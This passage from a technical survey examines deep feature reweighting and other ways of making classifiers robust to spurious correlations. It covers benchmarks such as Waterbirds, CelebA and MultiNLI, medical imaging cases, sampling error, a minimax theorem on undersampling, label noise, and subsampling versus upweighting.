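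The problem was measured on MNIST-CIFAR images by replacing one half of an image at a time with a half from another image and recording how much the network's output changed. The vehicle half accounted for 69.9% of the change after standard training and 81.6% after DFR, compared with 95.6% for a network trained without any correlation. Individual grid positions usually responded to only one of the halves, so the mixing occurred mainly when the positions were averaged.

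Chew and Wang therefore replaced the average with a small module that learns which positions to use, and trained it together with the last layer on balanced data. The vehicle's share rose to 95.2%. Accuracy on the minority groups improved over DFR on all six datasets tested, by 1.2 to 4.0 points. The module did not help with coloured digits, where the core and spurious features occupy the same place.

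Another objection is that later layers may discard useful information in earlier ones. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, respond by retraining on features from every layer. They first fit a linear layer on all the features, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. They then keep the features with the largest weights and fit a new classifier on those, using balanced data.

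| Dataset | DFR | All-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| HAM10000 (skin images) | 67.3 | 69.7 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 | 90.9 |

These worst-group accuracies give the objection limited support. The gain on the skin images is no larger than the variation between runs. The gain on CelebA is clearer, but it only brings the method level with the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained from the last layer alone. Most of the selected features also came from the later layers, so the network seems to have discarded little useful information on these datasets.

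### Medical images

In medical data, a group can be missing altogether. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive. Nearly half of the benign cases have a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant cases do. Le and colleagues digitally added patches to malignant images to fill the missing group for retraining and testing. The table gives accuracy in percent.

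| Group | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before retraining. Benign lesions without a patch became the worst group after retraining, so worst-group accuracy as usually defined rose to 77.7%.

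The patches may not have caused the original failure. Before retraining, the network was as accurate on malignant lesions with a patch as on those without. The training set had more than seven benign images for every malignant one, and this imbalance alone could make a network miss malignant cases. The 98.6% result after retraining may also be misleading, since the network might have learned to recognize the artificial patches.

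Le and colleagues then looked at which parts of the image activated individual features. Some features responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch, and DFR could separate these. DFR also kept some features that responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. This agrees with Chew and Wang's account of mixed features, although it rests on a few examples.

In a chest X-ray experiment, the diagnostic information was present but DFR used it poorly. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained networks to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The spurious feature was a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and 75% of the positive training cases had one. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. On a test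 set of positive cases without a drain and negative cases with one, standard training scored 0.23, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Kina and Petersen then adjusted the output scores separately for patients with and without a drain, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. This raised the AUROC to 0.73 without changing the network's weights, so the original scores must already have contained diagnostic information. On a combined measure of performance on typical and atypical cases, the adjusted network scored 0.73 and DFR scored 0.56. The comparison is not quite even, because the adjustment requires knowing at test time whether the patient has a drain and DFR does not, and the test set had only 100 images. Still, missing features alone are unlikely to explain DFR's low score.

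### One percent or fewer conflicting examples

Recent work on severe bias often tests methods other than DFR, but some of it is relevant to what a frozen network contains. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (de Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that removes parts of a trained network and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. Like DFR, this method can use only what the network has already learned. The experiments use Corrupted-CIFAR10, a set of everyday images in ten classes, where the spurious feature is the type of image corruption. The table gives average accuracy on unbiased test data, in percent.

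| Conflicting training examples | Original network | After pruning | After pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22.0 | 21.9 | 34.2 |
| 1% | 26.9 | 23.1 | 42.4 |
| 2% | 33.4 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| 5% | 47.2 | 55.4 | 57.2 |

Pruning alone helped at 2% and 5%, but at 1% or below only changing the weights helped. This is consistent with the frozen network lacking good core features, but does not prove it. De Moura Matos and colleagues chose which parts to remove using the same skewed training data, so the conflicting examples may have been too few, or too well memorized, to guide the choice. The result at 1% also varied widely between runs.

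The threshold depends on how hard the core feature is to learn. On handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, pruning raised accuracy from 66.1% to 88.3% when only 0.3% of examples were conflicting.

### When the first stage sets the limit

A poor result despite plentiful retraining data is the clearest sign that the network's learned features are limiting its performance. Kirichenko and colleagues got such a result when they tried to make an ImageNet classifier rely on the shapes of objects instead of their textures. On images where the two conflict, the original network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on about 1.2 million images with altered textures raised the figure only to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%.

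Varying the size of the retraining set can therefore give a rough test of what limits worst-group accuracy. If worst-group accuracy is still rising as retraining examples are added, the limit is probably the size of the set. If it has levelled off well below that of a network trained on balanced data, the limit is probably the features.

Rarity alone does not keep a network from learning the core feature in the first stage. The network can miss it when almost no training examples conflict with the spurious feature, the core feature is much harder to learn, and pretraining has not already supplied it. MNIST-CIFAR at 100% correlation met all three conditions. Changing one condition can be enough to make the core feature recoverable. Making 1% of the examples conflicting did so for the vehicles, and an easier core feature, the digits 7 and 9, was recoverable with no other change. The network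 can also miss the core feature at a lower correlation if the training set is too small to teach it, as with Waterbirds without pretraining. If the learned features mix the core and spurious signals, retraining can still help, but some dependence on the spurious feature will remain.

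## How the smallest group limits the retraining set

Even with good features, DFR has to estimate how to weight them from the balanced retraining set. If the smallest group has few examples, the whole set is small, and the fitted last layer depends heavily on which examples were sampled (*sampling error*).

### Few examples and many features

With 2,048 features and only about 500 held-out pictures, as on Waterbirds, a linear layer can almost always classify the retraining set perfectly, even with randomly assigned classes. Many layers fit the set equally well, and most rely partly on coincidences in the data.

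A rough calculation shows how common these coincidences are. The balanced Waterbirds set has 266 pictures of each class. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 and no relation to the class. The difference between its averages in the two classes then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{266}+\tfrac{1}{266}} \approx 0.087.$$

If all 2,048 features were useless, about 100 of them (5%) would still, by chance, differ between the classes by more than 0.17. With an eighth as many pictures, about 100 would differ by more than 0.48, and a regression could easily weight them as if they were useful.

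Group balancing removes the link between class and background, but it doesn't make the 133 waterbirds on land any more representative. If many of them are gulls, for example, the new layer may work poorly on ducks in a forest.

### Penalties, averaging and the number of layers

DFR's L1 penalty reduces this sampling error. Kirichenko and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA with the penalty, compared with 87.7% and 86.0% without it. In their ImageNet background experiments, which had up to 45,000 pictures, they instead used an L2 penalty, which shrinks the weights without removing any.

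Evidence is mixed on whether the penalty has to be L1. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, found similar performance with L1 and L2. They trained the layer in many small steps, which they believe keeps an L1 penalty from producing exact zeros. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, used a standard logistic regression program and found that L1 did better. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5% with L1 and 89.5% with L2 on Waterbirds, 83.5% and 82.6% on CelebA, and 81.6% and 75.0% on CivilComments. Their method weights examples instead of discarding them, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to DFR.

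Averaging several fits reduces a different part of the error. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues got about 85% from one balanced subset and 88.6% from the average of three, with little further gain from more. To see what averaging can and cannot do, let H be the whole held-out set and $w_k$ one weight from the fit on the k-th random subset. The variance of the average of ten fits is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar w) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[w_k \mid H]\big) + \tfrac{1}{10}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(w_k \mid H)\big].$$

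The last term comes from the random choice of majority examples, and averaging ten fits divides it by ten. The other term comes from the held-out set itself, including its few minority examples. Every subset contains the same minority examples, so averaging does not reduce the error they cause.

This also explains why averaging matters more on some datasets than on others. On CelebA, each subset contains 182 of the 8,535 non-blond women in the validation set, or 2%, and ten subsets together contain about 19%. On Waterbirds, one subset contains 28% of the landbirds on land, and every subset contains all the waterbirds.

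Stromberg and colleagues found the same pattern. On CelebA, averaging ten fits raised worst-group accuracy from 84.1% to 87.3% and cut its standard deviation between runs from 3.3 points to 0.5. On Waterbirds the gain was only 0.2 points. On CivilComments, where even the smallest group has about a thousand examples in their retraining set, averaging made no difference.

Refitting less of the network also helps, partly because there are fewer weights to fit, but the features that the refit starts from matter more. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last two layers, which added about a million weights, they lost nothing on Waterbirds and about one point on CelebA. Refitting every layer on Waterbirds failed badly from random weights (35.6%) but not from ImageNet weights (89.3%), although both runs adjust the same number of weights.

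### A theoretical limit

Balancing discards most of the majority data, so a cleverer method might seem able to do better by keeping it. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, proved that in the worst case it cannot do much better. (Undersampling is another name for subsampling.)

In their setting, each example has a single feature x between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of two classes. The training set has $n_{\text{maj}}$ examples from a majority group and $n_{\min}$ from a minority group, and the method can use their group labels. The test data are half majority and half minority. A method's *excess error* is its expected test error minus that of the best possible classifier. The *minimax* excess error is the lowest worst-case excess error that any method can achieve across the data distributions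 considered.

The simplest version of the theorem treats a rare class as the minority group. It assumes that the density of each class changes gradually with x, by no more than the distance between any two points. Under this assumption,

$$\text{minimax excess error} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{600\,n_{\min}^{1/3}}.$$

The size of the majority group does not appear in this expression. To classify an example at x, a method has to determine which class has the higher density there. Unlimited majority data would give the majority density exactly, but only minority examples provide information about the minority density.

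Chatterji and colleagues also proved that a very simple method achieves this rate. It subsamples the majority group to $n_{\min}$ examples, divides the range of x into K equal bins, and predicts the more common class in each bin. The exponent comes from the choice of K. Within a bin, the density can vary by up to 1/K, so wide bins blur it. But each bin contains only about $n_{\min}/K$ minority examples, so the estimated density has a random error of about $\sqrt{K/n_{\min}}$. The two errors are equal when

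$$\frac{1}{K} = \sqrt{\frac{K}{n_{\min}}}, \qquad \text{so} \quad K = n_{\min}^{1/3},$$

and both are then $n_{\min}^{-1/3}$.

Because of the cube root, halving the bound takes eight times as many minority examples, such as 448 instead of 56. If a classifier's excess error followed the same rate, it would fall from 12 percentage points to 6. Increasing the number of majority examples eightfold would not change the bound.

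Only the bound's rate is informative, because its constant, 1/600, is tiny. For 56 minority examples, the bound shows only that the excess error is at least 0.04 percentage points.

### When majority examples help

A second version of the theorem covers groups that differ in their inputs but follow the same rule for assigning classes. Majority examples can then help if the two groups contain similar inputs. Chatterji and colleagues measure this similarity by the *overlap* τ, which is 0 if the groups share no inputs and 1 if their inputs have the same distribution. (Formally, τ is 1 minus the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of inputs.) They assume that the probability of each class changes gradually with x, and prove that

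$$\text{minimax excess error} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{200\,\big((2-\tau)\,n_{\min} + \tau\, n_{\text{maj}}\big)^{1/3}}.$$

Majority examples contribute little if τ is much smaller than $n_{\min}/n_{\text{maj}}$. The table applies the formula to 100 minority and 10,000 majority examples, a ratio of 0.01, and shows how much of the original bound remains when one group is made eight times as large.

| Overlap τ | Eight times the minority examples | Eight times the majority examples |
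|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 51% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 56% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 50% |

At high overlap, the theorem no longer shows that subsampling is the best choice. The guarantee for subsampling still depends only on $n_{\min}$, but the lower bound also falls as majority data are added, so a method that uses all the data might do better.

How this applies to DFR depends on what the features describe. When whole pictures are compared, the group of birds on their usual background barely overlaps with the group on the other background. If the features described only the bird, the two groups would be nearly alike, and majority pictures would be almost as useful as minority ones. A trained network's features describe both bird and background, so the actual overlap is somewhere between these two cases.

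The theorem also allows any rule that changes gradually, whereas DFR fits only a linear one. Extending the bin argument to d features gives an error that shrinks as $n_{\min}^{-1/(d+2)}$. With 2,048 features, eight times as much data would then reduce the error by only 0.1%, and a few hundred pictures would be useless. A few hundred pictures work on Waterbirds because the trained features make the classes nearly separable by a linear rule. The theorem therefore does not determine how quickly retraining improves when the features are good.

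Chatterji and colleagues tested the main prediction on whole networks, using cat and dog photographs from CIFAR-10. They started with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, kept a fifth of them for validation, and trained with loss functions that weight the rare class more heavily. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 percentage points. Adding only cats gave little or no gain and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both in the original 5:1 ratio was less than 2 points better than adding only dogs. The prediction held even though these networks also learned their features, but the experiment covers one pair of classes with no separate spurious feature.

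On some datasets, majority data are more useful than the worst case suggests. Chatterji and colleagues cite worst-group accuracies on MultiNLI of 68.9% for subsampling and 78.0% for the best method that used all the data.

### Measured curves

LaBonte and colleagues measured how the number of worst-group examples affects retraining. They started from a small balanced set and replaced some of the worst group with other examples of the same class, keeping the total constant. On CelebA, the balanced set had 92 pictures per group. Keeping only 25% of the blond men left 23 of them and increased the blond women to 161. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, they reduced two groups because both had poor accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

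| Worst-group examples, relative to the balanced set | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 53.5 | 61.1 | 75.3 | 67.3 |
| 12.5% | 63.1 | 72.0 | 75.5 | 67.6 |
| 25% | 73.6 | 78.2 | 75.5 | 67.8 |
| 50% | 83.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 67.9 |
| 100% | 90.4 | 88.7 | 76.1 | 68.3 |
| Standard training, no retraining | 72.4 | 44.1 | 63.8 | 67.4 |

On CelebA, each doubling from 12.5% onwards added 5 to 6 points. On Waterbirds, each doubling added 7 to 11 points, but at 12.5% there were too few worst-group pictures (about four per worst group), and the retrained classifier was 9 points worse than the original network.

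These curves overstate the effect of having fewer examples. As the worst group shrinks, the set also becomes less balanced, which makes the spurious feature more predictive and the regression more likely to rely on it. Accuracy would probably fall more slowly if the set shrank but stayed balanced.

The curves for CivilComments and MultiNLI are almost flat. On CivilComments, nearly all the improvement over standard training was already present at 2.5%, and it came from balancing the classes. On MultiNLI, retraining barely helped at any point. The features may not be the reason, because Kirichenko and colleagues gained almost 9 points on MultiNLI with DFR and a larger retraining set.

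Results from different experiments suggest that the CelebA curve levels off at around 90 blond men. LaBonte and colleagues got 88.7% from balanced retraining with 92 blond men. Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.3% with 182, and 89.0% with 1,387 held out of the first stage. The networks and fitting procedures differ, but accuracy was similar with 15 times as many blond men. At that point, the features or label errors probably limit accuracy more than the size of the retraining set does.

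On Waterbirds, more minority examples may still help. Kirichenko and colleagues got 89.9% worst-group accuracy with 56 new images of waterbirds on land and 92.9% with 133, but in the 56-image case the network had seen no minority examples in the first stage of training.

### Very small retraining sets

When few held-out examples have group labels, even fewer of them come from the minority group. LaBonte and colleagues reduced the group labels to 1% of the held-out data, which left 6 labelled pictures in Waterbirds and 99 in CelebA. A random sample of 99 CelebA pictures contains fewer than one blond man on average. Held-out data may be equally scarce in real applications. Hill and colleagues used 20% of the Waterbirds training set for retraining, and a sample of that size would be expected to contain only about 11 waterbirds on land.

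At the smallest sizes, DFR lost more accuracy than *selective last-layer finetuning* (SELF), a method that LaBonte and colleagues introduced. SELF adjusts the existing last layer on a few selected held-out examples instead of fitting a new one, which limits how much a small set can change the weights. The best version selects the examples on which the trained network's predictions differ most from those of a copy saved earlier in training. It reached 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA with no group labels in the retraining set, although some group labels were used to choose its settings.

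Choosing the examples at random worked less reliably. LaBonte and colleagues tried random sets of 20, 100 and 500 examples and kept the best size for each benchmark. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA averaged 80.2% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

The number of minority examples does not fully explain these results. On CelebA, blond men made up between 2% and 25% of the selected set, depending on the version of SELF, yet average worst-group accuracy stayed between 82% and 85%. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that other properties of the selected examples also matter, but the results vary too much between runs to show which ones.

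### Wrong group labels

Errors in group labels are especially damaging when one group is much smaller than another, because even a low error rate in the large group can add many wrong examples to the small one. Suppose annotators record the wrong background for a random 1% of the Waterbirds training pictures. About 11 of the 1,057 pictures of waterbirds on water would then be labeled "waterbird on land", along with about 55 of the 56 pictures that belong in that group. About one in six of the group's 66 pictures would be mislabeled.

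In general, if the error rate is p, the share of wrong examples in the labelled minority group is

$$\frac{p\,n_{\text{maj}}}{p\,n_{\text{maj}} + (1-p)\,n_{\min}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\text{maj}}$ are the true sizes of the minority and majority groups within the class. Half of the labelled group is wrong when p equals the minority group's share of its class. For waterbirds on land, that happens at an error rate of 5%.

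DFR then balances the labels but not the actual groups. Stromberg and colleagues calculated the result for two equal classes, each with one minority group that makes up a share $\pi_0$ of the whole dataset. After balancing, each minority group's true share is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi_0}{4\,\pi_p} + \frac{p\,\pi_0}{4\,(\tfrac12-\pi_p)}, \qquad \pi_p = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\,(\tfrac12-\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_p$ is the share that the group appears to have. If each minority group is 5% of its class, $\pi_0$ is 2.5%. Without errors, balancing raises this share to 25%. With an error rate of 1% it reaches only 21.0%, with 5% it reaches 12.6%, and with 20% it reaches 4.7%. At 50% the labels are random and balancing leaves the share at 2.5%.

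Stromberg and colleagues then added random errors to the group labels of held-out data and retrained the last layer on subsets balanced by those labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The second column gives the result of the formula above for the smallest group in the validation data, and the last column shows the results of retraining with equal classes and no group labels. The coloured digits are a two-class dataset in which 90% of the digits have their class's usual colour.

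| Dataset | Wrong examples in smallest group at 5% error | No errors | 5% | 10% | 20% | Equal classes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 70% | 73.2 | 68.0 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| CelebA | 45% | 86.1 | 84.1 | 83.0 | 78.8 | 74.5 |
| Coloured digits | 32% | 95.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 93.2 | 91.5 |
| CivilComments | 7% | 80.7 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 81.6 |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 92.1 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 91.4 |

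The datasets with the most wrong examples in the smallest group lost the most accuracy. On MultiNLI, an error rate of 10% removed almost all the benefit of the group labels. Accuracy on CelebA fell more slowly and stayed well above the 44.3% that retraining gave with no balancing. Wrong gender labels leave the hair-colour classes equal, so the retrained classifier keeps the benefit of class balancing.

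The Waterbirds result is misleadingly reassuring because the validation set has equal numbers of each class on land and on water. Errors therefore swap similar numbers of pictures in both directions, and the groups stay balanced. Errors would do much more harm in a retraining set with the same mix as the training data, as in the example with 11 wrong pictures out of 66.

Averaging over balanced subsets does not solve the problem of wrong labels, because every subset is drawn using those same labels. In a separate set of CelebA runs by Stromberg and colleagues, averaging added 3.2 points with correct labels but only 0.4 points when 20% of the labels were wrong.

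Another option is to ignore the group labels. Stromberg and colleagues first fit a linear layer with a strong L1 penalty to the unbalanced held-out data, so that it relies mainly on the spurious feature. They treat its mistakes as likely minority examples and give them more weight when fitting the final layer. This method scored 83.5% on CelebA and 68.5% on MultiNLI, whatever the error rate in the group labels. Group balancing scored 2.5 points higher on CelebA and 4.7 points higher on MultiNLI when the labels were correct, but it fell behind at an error rate of 10% on CelebA and 5% on MultiNLI.

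These experiments may underestimate the damage in practice. Stromberg and colleagues tuned every method on a separate set with correct group labels, which a real project may not have. Real labeling mistakes are also unlikely to be random, because annotators will make more of them on ambiguous pictures, such as a bird on a muddy shore.

Errors in the class labels can be even worse. If 1% of the 3,498 landbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set were labeled "waterbird", 35 of them would join the 56 waterbirds on land. Nearly 40% of the smallest group would then be landbirds, and the regression would learn to classify them as waterbirds. When the smallest group has only a few dozen examples, checking all their labels by hand takes little time and is probably worthwhile.

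## Discarding data or reweighting it

DFR equalizes the groups by subsampling, which discards most of the majority examples. Two other methods keep all the data. *Upsampling* picks a group at random and then an example from that group, so every group appears equally often in training and examples from small groups are repeated many times. *Upweighting* uses each example as often as standard training does, but multiplies its loss by a weight that is larger for rarer groups.

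If there are K groups and group g makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the data, each example in group g usually gets weight $1/(K\pi_g)$. On the Waterbirds training set, the weight is 0.34 for landbirds on land and 21.4 for waterbirds on land, so one waterbird on land counts as much as about 62 landbirds on land.

### The same solution with unlimited data

With unlimited data, the choice of method makes no difference, because the weights cancel the group shares:

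$$\sum_g \pi_g \cdot \frac{1}{K\pi_g}\,\mathbb{E}_g[\ell] \;=\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_g \mathbb{E}_g[\ell].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_g[\ell]$ is the expected loss on an example from group g. The left side is the loss that upweighting minimizes, and the right side is the expected loss on data with groups of equal size, which subsampling and upsampling minimize. Stromberg and colleagues use this argument to prove that subsampling and upweighting have the same best solution for any loss function and any number of groups. *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods* (2024) extends the comparison to mixup, which trains on blends of two examples.

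With limited data, simple statistics favour keeping everything. Suppose the loss of a fixed classifier has the same variance σ² within every group. The variance of its estimated group-balanced loss is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K^2}\sum_g \frac{1}{n_g} \ \text{ with upweighting,} \qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{K\,n_{\min}} \ \text{ with subsampling.}$$

On the Waterbirds training set, the variance is σ²/652 with upweighting and σ²/224 with subsampling. Upweighting all 4,795 pictures is as precise as having 652 pictures split equally among the groups, about three times as many as subsampling keeps. The 56 waterbirds on land limit the gain because they account for 73% of the variance that remains with upweighting.

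This calculation assumes a fixed classifier. In training, the model adapts to the weighted examples, and a flexible enough model can fit all of them.

### Why weights can stop working

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues had already found that upweighting minority groups did not help ordinary networks that could fit all their training data. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) then studied how this problem depends on model size by training increasingly large models with upweighted groups. A model is *overparameterized* if it has more than enough parameters to fit every training example. For CelebA, they widened a small image network. For Waterbirds, they fitted a logistic regression to between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of features from a frozen network.

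Larger models had higher average accuracy but lower worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, the smallest network reached 74.4% on the worst group, while networks that fitted all the training data fell below 40%. On Waterbirds, the best worst-group accuracy was 73.4%, from a model with only 90 random features, and no model that fitted all the training data exceeded 57.6%. The large models classified every minority training example correctly, so the errors came from memorizing those examples.

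The logistic loss explains why the weights did not prevent this. For an example that the model classifies correctly with a large margin m, the loss is approximately $e^{-m}$. Giving the example a weight c changes this to

$$c\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log c)}.$$

A weight of 62 thus has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 62, or about 4.1. Once a linear model without a penalty separates all the training examples, further training keeps increasing every margin, and a fixed difference of 4.1 becomes negligible. The direction of the weight vector then approaches the *maximum-margin classifier*, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples:

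$$\hat w = \arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert=1}\; \min_i\; y_i\,(w\cdot x_i).$$

The classes are coded here as $y_i = +1$ and $-1$. The group weights do not appear in this formula, so the model ends up with the same boundary with or without them. Subsampling can change the boundary by removing some of the examples nearest to it.

Sagawa and colleagues argue that this boundary depends on the spurious feature because, among all the solutions that fit the training data, training favours those that memorize the fewest examples. Suppose that a rule based on the bird gets 10% of the Waterbirds training pictures wrong. A model using this rule must memorize about 480 pictures to fit the whole training set, while a model using the background must memorize only the 240 pictures of birds in unusual places. After subsampling to 224 pictures, a model using the background must memorize 112 pictures and one using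 the bird only about 22, so training favours the bird rule instead.

They make the argument precise for a linear model with a core feature, a spurious feature and many noise features that can identify individual examples. They measure how much the model memorizes by the squared length of its weight vector. A model that uses the spurious feature needs a squared length of at most a constant plus an amount proportional to the number of minority examples, whereas one that uses only the core feature needs at least an amount proportional to the size of the whole dataset. They prove that the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group when there are at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example and the core feature is much noisier than the spurious one. Without the noise features, the error of an upweighted model can stay below one quarter.

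The effect also appears with less extreme imbalance. In a simulation with 90% majority examples, worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. Large models did better than small ones when the groups were equal in size or when the spurious feature carried no information.

Subsampling also removed the disadvantage of large models on the real benchmarks. On CelebA, a large network trained on subsampled data reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, 10.5 points higher than the best upweighted network. Their average accuracies were about the same (88.9% and 88.7%).

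### How the shape of the data matters

Discarding data can help a maximum-margin classifier even when there are no noise features to memorize. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) showed that the benefit depends on the tails of the data (how far the most extreme examples lie from the average).

In the simplest case, there is one feature and two classes, and the boundary is halfway between the two closest examples of opposite classes. If each class follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the most extreme value in a larger sample tends to be further from the mean. The highest of 100 values is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 is 3.9 above it. With 10,000 examples of one class and 100 of the other, the boundary therefore moves about 0.7 standard deviations towards the rare class. Subsampling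 the common class to 100 returns the boundary, on average, to the midpoint between the class means.

If the values are instead spread uniformly over a fixed range, both samples reach almost to the edge of their range, and the boundary hardly moves. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that subsampling has no reliable advantage in this case and sometimes leaves the boundary further from the middle.

The absolute differences in error can be tiny, because the theory assumes that a boundary can separate all the training data. If the class means in the Gaussian example are eight standard deviations apart, the rare class has an error of about 0.04% before subsampling and 0.003% after it. The result is better at explaining why subsampling lowers the rare class's error than why models fail on a third or more of a group.

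When the groups rather than the classes differ in size, the boundary tilts so that the classifier relies more on the spurious feature. We can picture each group as a round cloud of points that gets wider as the sample grows. If the majority group's cloud completely surrounds the minority group's, no minority example is close enough to the boundary to affect it, and the classifier converges to the one it would have learned without any minority examples. For uniform data, which has no tails, the classifier instead converges to one that uses only the core feature.

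The majority's cloud of examples surrounds the minority's only if its radius exceeds the minority's by more than the distance between their centres. With 10,000 and 100 Gaussian examples, the radii differ by only about 1.3 standard deviations. The proof of complete reliance on the spurious feature therefore applies to groups that overlap heavily along that feature, but not directly to a background that the network can recognize almost perfectly.

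Chaudhuri and colleagues compared subsampling with standard training, but their conclusions also apply to upweighting if training continues until it reaches the maximum-margin classifier. They tested subsampling on real features by refitting last layers, using either all 2,048 features or only the first four *principal components*, the combinations of features along which the data vary most. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

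| Benchmark | Features | Standard training | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | All 2,048 | 63 | 88 |
| Waterbirds | Four components | 66 | 89 |
| CelebA | All 2,048 | 36 | 83 |
| CelebA | Four components | 40 | 83 |

The gain from subsampling was almost the same with four features, so it does not depend on having thousands of them. But the experiment did not include upweighting, and any method that balanced the groups might have produced a similar gain.

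In practice, training may also stop while the last layer is still far from the maximum-margin classifier. Hill and colleagues retrained last layers without a penalty for ten times the usual number of steps, and the layers still had not converged to it. A group's smallest margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. The maximum-margin theory describes where training would eventually lead, so reweighting can still affect a last layer whose training stops earlier.

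### Whole networks

Idrissi and colleagues compared subsampling and upsampling by fine-tuning whole pretrained image and language networks. They tuned every method by worst-group accuracy on the validation set and ran each combination of settings five times. For subsampling, they chose one balanced subset before training and used it throughout, whereas DFR draws subsets repeatedly. The table gives test worst-group accuracy in percent, using the four-group version of CivilComments.

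| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Group upsampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

The differences between subsampling and upsampling were small on every benchmark compared with the variation between runs. Group DRO had a higher mean only because of MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words are too rare in that dataset to dominate training, so completely removing their correlation with the class does more harm than good. Group DRO can correct a mild correlation more gently.

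The tie depended on careful tuning. When Idrissi and colleagues removed early stopping and penalized the network's weights only weakly, the mean for upsampling fell by 12 points, to 66.4%. The mean for subsampling fell by only 1.5 points, to 77.3%. Group DRO, which also gives some groups more weight, lost 10.3 points.

The best settings reflect the same difference. On Waterbirds, the best upsampling run stopped after 3 of a maximum 360 passes through the data and used the strongest penalty available. The best subsampling run continued for about 175 passes with a penalty one hundredth as strong. Someone without group labels for validation would have trouble knowing when to stop an upsampling run.

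Idrissi and colleagues point out that stopping early makes upsampling resemble subsampling, because the network has not yet trained on all the majority examples. If each pass draws as many pictures as the Waterbirds training set contains, three passes cover about 64% of the landbirds on land and use each waterbird on land about 64 times. Upsampling still uses far more majority pictures than subsampling, but it also gives the network many more chances to memorize the minority.

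Subsampling was also much faster, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 33 for upsampling and 39 for Group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first because it is faster and needs less tuning.

In newer experiments, Hill and colleagues tracked worst-group accuracy throughout training for all three methods. They trained whole networks three times per method with a weak penalty, making 100 passes through the data on Waterbirds and 20 on the other benchmarks.

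| Benchmark | Group subsampling | Group upsampling | Group upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Stable | Stable | Slight fall |
| CelebA | Stable | Collapse | Collapse |
| CivilComments | Stable | Collapse | Collapse |
| MultiNLI | Stable | Stable | Collapse |

The collapses on CelebA and CivilComments agree with the earlier finding that reweighting deteriorates in long training. LaBonte and colleagues had seen similar collapses when balancing classes. It is harder to explain why upsampling stayed stable on Waterbirds, where the smallest group has only 56 images and should be the easiest to memorize. The size of the smallest group alone therefore does not predict when reweighting will fail.

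Results on MultiNLI also show that upsampling and upweighting can behave differently, although they minimize the same loss on average. Hill and colleagues attribute the collapse under upweighting to too much emphasis on noisy minority examples. Training in small batches may also contribute. With 32 sentence pairs per batch, only about one batch in five contains an entailment pair with a negation word, but that pair counts 44 times as much as an entailment pair without one. Upsampling puts about five such pairs in every batch at normal weight, so the updates are steadier.

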